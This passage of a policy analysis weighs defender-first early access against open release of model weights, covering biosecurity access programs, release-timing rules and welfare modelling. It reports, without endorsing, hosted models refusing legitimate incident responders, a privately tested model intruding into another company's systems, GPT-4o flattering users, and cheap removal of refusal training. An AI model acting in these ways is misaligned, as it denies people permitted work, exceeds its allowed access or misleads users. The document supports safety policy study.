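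The board changed its mind partly because of the missing system, but also because the revised papers explained the risks more clearly and it had heard more about how the findings could help countries monitor the virus. Still, selective access was no longer a practical option after about three months.

The plan had lacked any agreement on who would hold the full papers, who would judge requests for them, or what would happen to a recipient who passed them on. Restricted papers also fitted poorly into American law and policy. Policy since 1985 had been to leave basic research unrestricted unless the government classified it, and the usual exemption from export controls depended on open publication.

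Sharing the findings with other countries was probably harder. Some of the countries that most needed them were those where H5N1 was infecting birds and people. One of these, Indonesia, had stopped sharing virus samples in 2007, partly because it feared it couldn't afford the vaccines that others made from them. WHO members had agreed only in May 2011 on new rules for sharing flu viruses and the resulting benefits, such as vaccines. A US government list of approved readers could have damaged that agreement.

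The restrictions also came late, after the experiments were finished, the papers were with the journals, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. Heron's developer would be better placed if it settled the rules before the model existed. Hosted access would also solve the problem of who holds the secret and let the developer revoke a user's access. But it wouldn't resolve which foreign laboratories have a legitimate need, or what to do with a hazardous finding after the early-access window ends.

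### A repair for screening software

In a later case that went better, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft scientists, found that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins in ways that some DNA screening programs missed. They privately told the makers of those programs and some DNA suppliers, and helped them improve the software before publishing *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in October 2025.

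According to Microsoft, the confidential work took ten months, about two and a half times as long as Heron's window. The improved programs caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. The repair could spread quickly because fairly few companies ran the vulnerable software. It did nothing about suppliers that don't screen orders at all.

The team also arranged to share its sensitive data through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organization in Geneva. IBBIS holds the data and reviews requests, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous material. The journal *Science* accepted this arrangement. The H5N1 papers had no one to hold the sensitive data and judge requests for it. However, a data file is easier to look after than a model that produces new findings every day.

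### Programs at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a hosted model for life-science research, in April 2026 and launched Rosalind Biodefense in May. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes free access for developers of defensive tools and a separate route for selected US and allied government agencies. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CEPI.

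OpenAI's *Request access* requires institutions that want to use GPT-Rosalind to have a research purpose with clear public benefit, a person responsible for safety, and controls against misuse by their own staff. OpenAI also checks the applicant's government identity document. A second program covers OpenAI's mainline models. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend these customers without a refund.

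In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI describes another scheme, for selected institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI admits that the standard safeguards can create a lot of friction for legitimate researchers.

Anthropic set up its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. By September 2026, it had enrolled the first participants, who could use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to professional research. The public version, Fable 5.1, is the same model, but Anthropic passes requests about life-science research to its Opus models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces a newer model for the program and says Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety.

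| Program | Model, all hosted | Who can apply or take part | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind research preview | GPT-Rosalind | Institutions doing research with clear public benefit | Safety lead, staff controls, identity check |
| Rosalind Biodefense | GPT-Rosalind, free of charge | Qualified teams worldwide | Review of the proposal, its biosecurity and its access controls |
| OpenAI's government access | GPT-Rosalind | Selected US and allied agencies | Limited missions, authorized users, expert review of results |
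| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's mainline models | Vetted organizations with a suitable research purpose | 24-hour reporting, suspension |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos 5.1, then 5.2 | Vetted life scientists; in September, US organizations only | Adapted biology safeguards, 30-day data retention by default |

The programs have produced little public evidence of protection so far. Livermore was examining how AI could help it choose and test possible countermeasures, and Johns Hopkins intended to add GPT-Rosalind to a protein-engineering system. CEPI was getting access while it worked on vaccines against epidemic threats, including an Ebola outbreak then under way. These are plans and early projects, and neither company appears to have reported a vaccine, test or detection system in use that came from its program. Neither has tied its program to a later release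 of weights.

A small public-health laboratory could be the first to see a new disease, but it may struggle to get early access because it might have no one to run the required staff controls. Anthropic's American participants could move faster together, but an outbreak can start anywhere. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more domestic and international partners. Its AI for Science program gives scientists free credits, but these don't solve the access problem because they don't cover restricted models.

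Hosted access also puts long projects at risk of losing the model partway through. After the June suspension of Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access only for a set of US organizations. A software maintainer who loses a model for a month can resume scanning afterwards, but a vaccine developer may have to document its use of the model for years, so it needs a plan for losing access or changing models.

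Open weights would remove that risk, but they would also remove the safeguards these programs depend on. On Anthropic's benchmark for designing proteins that attach to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the company's general-purpose model Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. The scores are close, so on this task vetted users benefit mainly from fewer restrictions rather than from a more capable model.

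### Managed access for specialist tools

Many biological AI models are much smaller than GPT-Rosalind or Mythos and come from university groups, which often publish their code and weights by default. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, has proposed managed access for the riskier models. As with the tiers for cyber models, harmless tools can stay open, while users of more dangerous ones might have to prove who they are and use a hosted service.

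NTI's 2024 report *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* also recommends building safeguards into the tools and supporting the developers who have to do it. A university group with three programmers needs that support because it can't check identities or watch for misuse around the clock. A shared service could do this for many groups, as IBBIS does for sensitive data. But scientists value open tools because they can inspect and improve them, so a slow or unfair service would push some scientists towards open substitutes.

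Substitutes for a restricted model can appear quickly, as happened with AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Google DeepMind opened a free hosted version for non-commercial research on 8 May 2024 but did not release the weights. On 9 September, 124 days later, a start-up called Chai Discovery published the weights of Chai-1, which it reported was about as accurate. That gap was two days longer than Heron's window. On 11 November, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and offered the weights to academic researchers who applied and accepted its terms. This wasn't a defender-first release, because neither stage was reserved for biodefense and the weights never became fully open.

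## Ending the window and releasing the weights

Google DeepMind offered academics the weights of AlphaFold 3 two months after a start-up published a comparable model. Heron's developer could also see a rival release a comparable model before 1 July 2027, or reach that date with most of the known flaws unpatched. Before the defender window opens, the developer should decide what will end it, because by June its customers and its defenders may be pressing for different dates.

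### Three rules for ending a window

The developer could publish the weights on a fixed date, once defenders have completed an agreed amount of repair work, or once attackers can get an equally useful model elsewhere.

| Rule | Who decides | How to game it | How the window might never end | How it might end too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The developer, in advance | Start the clock before defenders have working accounts | Repeated postponements | The date comes before the fixes |
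| Milestones | Whoever measures the repairs | Count easy fixes, or stop looking for flaws | New findings outpace repairs | Patches count before users install them |
| Arrival of a substitute | Whoever tests rival models | Pick the test that gives the desired answer | Attackers keep their substitute secret | The rival model helps only some attackers |

A fixed date is the easiest rule to check, and it gives defenders a deadline to plan around. For example, Mistral opened a preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

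But a fixed date stays the same even if repairs fall behind. If the April update for the photo code fails to install on half the phones, Heron's weights still come out on 1 July. The developer could add a clause that lets it postpone the release in such cases, but it could also use that clause to keep a profitable hosted model exclusive for another year.

Commey recommends tying the release to milestones: tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source code that other software depends on, and help for organizations that can't ship fixes alone. But defenders may never reach these milestones. Suppose Heron's developer promised to wait until at least four in five affected devices were protected against 90% of the 3,000 serious flaws found by 1 June. After 92 days, that share of devices was protected against only 200 flaws. At the same pace, defenders would reach the required 2,700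 in July 2030. They would probably speed up, since maintainers had already patched another 700 flaws, but the rule could still keep the weights private for years.

A milestone that covers every new finding is even harder to reach. In Anthropic's open-source program, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 in May 2026 to 4,458 in November, even though maintainers kept fixing them. Heron's developer could avoid this problem by counting only flaws reported before a cut-off date, such as 30 April.

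The people who report progress may also have reasons to distort it. A security company with early access keeps an advantage over its competitors until the window ends, so it gains if repairs look slow, while a developer eager to publish gains if repairs look quick. Outside testers who sample real devices would be harder to influence than either.

Ending the window when a substitute arrives, because the head start is then over, can release the weights too early. A rival model that needs as many chips as Kimi K3 is little use to small-time criminals, and publishing a smaller Heron in response would give them a new tool. The rule can also keep the window open after the head start is over, because an intelligence service that has stolen Heron's weights won't announce it.

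Commey sees reason to review the decision when new foreign weights appear, running costs fall sharply, evidence shows that users are removing safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy promised fixes. A review is safer than automatic publication because it can lead to other responses, such as admitting more defenders to hosted access.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write safety standards, describes a staged release with a stricter condition. Trusted partners or the public first use the hosted model, and the developer publishes the weights later if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. Heron would probably never qualify, because the defenders' work doesn't change the model itself.

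A combination of rules would probably work best. Heron's developer could keep 1 July as the default and let an outside reviewer grant one extension, to 30 August at the latest, if the most important fixes aren't installed. A substitute would trigger an early review. The final date would prevent indefinite extensions, but it could force a release while a severe flaw was still unfixed. If the developer keeps the right to cancel in that case, the window could again last forever. No wording removes both risks, so the developer should say in advance whether it would rather release the weights too early or hold them too long.

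### What changes on release day

From 1 July, Heron's developer controls the model only on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this loss of control with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated the hosted GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

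Users can also strip out Heron's safeguards. Researchers have tried to make trained refusals harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues report that the best of these defences lasted only several hundred training steps (small adjustments to the weights) when other teams attacked them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Many attackers won't need to remove safeguards themselves, because people have already published thousands of open text models with the safeguards trained out.

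The developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data. In some experiments this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. But these models could still answer questions about those threats when someone gave them a textbook or scientific paper. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work at all for hacking, because attack and defence use such similar skills. If filtering left Heron unable to recognize the missing check, it wouldn't help the volunteers either.

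After the release, the developer also can't monitor use of Heron outside its own servers. If someone runs a copy elsewhere to scan a bank's software, the developer won't see it and can't warn the bank. Companies that rent out access to Heron can monitor their own customers, but an attacker can avoid them by running a private copy.

Flaws still unpatched become more dangerous on the same day, so the defenders have to reconsider whether to keep them secret. If Heron finds a flaw in an afternoon, attackers will soon know about it, so secrecy mainly stops users from protecting themselves, for instance by turning off the affected feature. If finding it took Heron weeks of expensive searching, secrecy may still give the maintainers time to fix it. The developer could sort the remaining findings this way in June, using its records of how long each one took to find.

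Defenders excluded from early access get the model when its weights are released, though many will struggle to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible. It calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end chips even when compressed, at a cost of about $200,000 excluding servers. Some newer models need less specialised equipment. Meta's Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

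A rural hospital would more likely rent the model. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) lists seven services that offered Muse Spark Open through an API. Commey cites AISI's estimates of the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network attack, in which the model processes 100 million tokens. An attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are advertised prices and leave out staff time, which is what the hospital lacks most. Attackers can also rent open models at these prices.

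### Which actors a restriction delays

Whether publishing Heron helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on who would have obtained something similar anyway. Commey measures this for each group separately. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of $\lambda_i$ a year, the chance that it still has none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. Immediate release gives the model to everyone, so the capability it adds by that time is

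$$\Delta C_i(t) = q_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t},$$

where $q_i$ is how useful the model is to that group. The table gives the results after one year. Each group's usefulness is 1 except in the last row, where it is 5 for the attackers.

| Case | Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Defenders' average wait | Added to capable attackers | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's baseline rates | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 0.39 | 0.50 |
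| Defenders find substitutes faster | 5 years | 8 months | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers find substitutes faster and get five times the use from the model | 6 months | 2 years | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the first row, capable attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within the year without any release, while ordinary defenders have a 50% chance, so restriction holds back defenders more. In the second row the opposite is true, and release adds nearly four times as much to attackers as to defenders. The last row shows that a model much more useful for attack than for defense can add more to attackers even if they would soon have had a substitute.

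Small-time attackers have almost no route other than release, so release gives them close to the full 1.0 in every row. Including them in the comparison can make a policy look bad even if it looks good when only spy agencies and maintainers are compared.

Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Restricting Heron then does nothing to that state's capability. Publishing it with safeguards is worthwhile if

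$$\Delta b + \Delta h_D - \Delta m > \rho\,\Delta I.$$

The left side is the yearly gains from wider access ($\Delta b$) and better defence ($\Delta h_D$), minus the added harm from small-time misuse ($\Delta m$). The right side is the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights ($\Delta I$), converted to a yearly loss using the discount rate $\rho$.

With Commey's illustrative baseline values, the access gain is 0.26, the added misuse is 0.21 and the yearly loss from irreversibility is 0.13. Better defence then has to be worth at least 0.08 a year to justify publishing the weights. If misuse by less capable attackers is twice as harmful, that minimum rises to 0.29. So "our rivals already have it" is a weak argument for publishing when many less capable attackers don't have it.

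### Four policies compared

Commey gives each of the four release policies a welfare score, which adds up the benefits of access and subtracts the expected harm. Later years count for less, and the score for every policy that ends in open weights includes the loss from irreversibility. The defender window ends in open weights with default safeguards, which capable attackers remove. In the baseline case, the safeguards deter 62% of small-time misuse and make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective.

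Commey then varied thirteen inputs at once, including how quickly attackers find substitutes, how much small-time misuse there is and the value of wider participation in defence. The main test used 2,048 combinations spread across chosen ranges, and a second test used wider ranges.

| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Share of the 2,048 settings in which it wins | Share with wider ranges |
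|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender window | −1.067 | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

At the baseline, the defender window beats immediate release with safeguards by only 0.045. The median gap between the best and second-best policies across all settings is 0.227, so the baseline result is close to a tie. The window also won 118 of its 642 settings by less than 0.01, which is too little to base a decision on.

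Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the inputs interact and didn't estimate them from data. A far-fetched combination also counts as much as a realistic one, so the 31.3% isn't the probability that a defender window is the best policy. The choice of ranges matters. With the wider ranges in the last column, controlled access moves from a distant third to nearly tied for first.

The calculation also favors the window because it uses the best length for each setting, from zero to two years, chosen with full knowledge of the inputs. No real developer has that knowledge. Commey counts a window of zero length as immediate release with safeguards, so the 43.6% is the share of settings in which the best length is zero. Heron's fixed 122 days would do worse than the optimized window in most settings. In some settings where the table lists the window as the best option, immediate release or controlled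 access could do better than a 122-day window.

The changes in the shares across the ranges are more informative than the totals. Controlled access is the best option in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for small-time misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share changes much less with attackers' substitution speed, falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. The share for immediate release with safeguards rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as wider participation in defence becomes more productive. A good estimate of how many petty criminals would use Heron may therefore be more useful than a better forecast of the next rival model.

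Commey's assumption about default safeguards looks optimistic given the evidence from Casper and colleagues. A small-time attacker doesn't need to know how to remove refusals if someone else has posted a version without them. By Commey's formulas, with the other baseline values unchanged, immediate release does worse than controlled access once safeguards deter less than about 42% of small-time misuse. The defender window does better than controlled access until that figure falls to roughly a fifth, mostly because the baseline window delays release by 1.72 years. A window of a few months would lose that protection much sooner.

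The comparison also assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. When Commey added delays of up to nine months to the baseline case, immediate release did better than the window only if defenders started using the model sooner than capable attackers did. That seems unlikely for the defenders who were left out of the window, because they may, like the hospital, first need to find a supplier, staff and money.

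### The record of releases

No developer appears to have run a defender window that ended in open weights, or publicly promised one. GPT-2's weights were released after a delay of 264 days and Kimi K3's after eleven, but neither delay was reserved for defenders. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss had no delay.

Two releases in October 2026 fit the same pattern. The weights of Mistral Large 4 came out 23 days after its preview, but customers could use the preview through Mistral's API. According to news.at, selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense get a specialised version. Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, but says it refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. That figure applies to the model as published, before anyone retrains it.

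Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. According to Arab48, the open model is based on Muse Spark 1.2, a later version than the first hosted Muse Spark, with additional safety training. Measuring the gap between hosted and open release from that first version would therefore be misleading. Meta said that the open model had passed Meta's release criteria. The safety training, like Mistral's adjustments to its safeguards, was work on the model and did not repair the software that someone might attack with it.

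Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 is still the closest example of early access for defenders, although paying customers could use the model during the delay. Z.ai's security partners may have had a short head start on some tasks if they could do things with the model that ordinary customers couldn't.

Better records would make such cases easier to judge. Commey suggests recording when each model was announced, when hosted access began, when its weights were published, and when a particular group could actually use it. For a defender window, a developer should also record when the selected defenders got access, because outsiders otherwise can't tell a head start from an ordinary product preview.

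### An open model in an emergency

The strongest practical case for open weights as a defensive tool is Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in. The company's staff used the open model GLM-5.2 after hosted models had refused to help. According to Commey, Hugging Face attributed the refusals to safeguards that treated the evidence as material for an attack.

OpenAI found that the intrusion was driven mainly by an internal research model it was testing with reduced safeguards. The model broke into another company's systems even though OpenAI had kept it private. Meanwhile, the safeguards on public hosted models hindered the people investigating the intrusion.

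The implication for Heron is less clear. GLM-5.2 was already public and could finish the analysis, even though it trailed the best hosted models by several months. Publishing the newest model would have added little in this case unless it did the work much faster or better. But if all open developers stopped publishing models, responders would eventually be using badly outdated ones against newer attacks.

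A private copy would also have worked. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that organizations have their own vetted model ready for work that hosted models refuse. A large company can arrange this in advance, but a small one may not have thought to. If the weights are open, it can download them during an emergency without asking permission, which no vetting scheme allows.

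Commey cautions that the case doesn't show how often hosted models refuse legitimate investigators, or how long it takes to get a refusal lifted. A provider could measure this fairly easily by giving responders the records of twenty past attacks and comparing how much they worked out in a day. Some would use the provider's ordinary hosted model, some a version for verified defenders, and some an open model. If responders with verified access did as well as those with the open model, the remaining arguments for open weights in emergencies would be confidentiality and speed of access.

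### Incentives to publish, wait or keep the model

A developer bears only part of the harm its model causes, so Commey writes its private goal as profit minus that share. Suppose each month of delay costs Heron's developer $2 million in lost sales and prevents $10 million of damage to other people. If the developer bears 10% of the damage, through lawsuits or a worse reputation, it saves $1 million by waiting and loses $2 million, so it publishes the weights early. It would wait only if it bore more than 20%.

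A developer can also have an incentive to keep the weights restricted. Hosted access brings in subscriptions, data about how people use the model, and customers who find it hard to leave. Commey points out that the developer gets these benefits whether or not the restriction protects anyone. If keeping Heron hosted earned an extra $2 million a month, its developer might find reasons to extend the window long after attackers had a substitute.

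A defender window hurts sales more than any of the delays in the release record. Moonshot and Mistral could sell hosted access to everyone while they prepared their weights, but Heron's developer has to turn away almost all paying customers for four months and then release the weights for free.

Licences can recover some of the income a developer loses by releasing a model's weights, because they can require large cloud companies to negotiate with the developer. Muse Spark Open is free to download, but companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement before they sell access to it through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Mistral also requires a commercial licence from anyone who offers Large 4 as a service. DeepSeek's permissive licences have no such limits.

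Licence terms against misuse won't stop attackers, who can ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes such terms as hard to enforce and cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

Meta keeps its stronger Muse Wonder model closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta gave security and performance as the reasons for generally not opening the company's most advanced technology. Keeping the best model closed also protects what Meta can charge for it. Since both motives lead to the same decision, outsiders can't tell which mattered more. They could learn more from a developer that published its conditions for release in advance and kept to them even when that hurt its business.

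Competition makes waiting harder. Gipiškis and colleagues note that if one developer restricts its model and another publishes an equally capable one, attackers can use the second. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025 that would prevent this, and the later American framework for early access is voluntary. Governments also have little control over foreign weights. American limits on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services give its government no way to recall copies held abroad.

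A foreign release is a reason to shorten a window, but not necessarily to skip it. If Heron's developer expects a comparable model in May, defenders can still use March and April. If the window continued into June, the developer would lose sales that month for little extra protection, and each company that fears being second has a reason to publish sooner. Z.ai's two-week delay is some evidence that a developer outside any American or European agreement might briefly hold back its weights. It is much weaker evidence that such a developer would wait four months, since Z.ai could keep selling GLM-5.3 during the delay.
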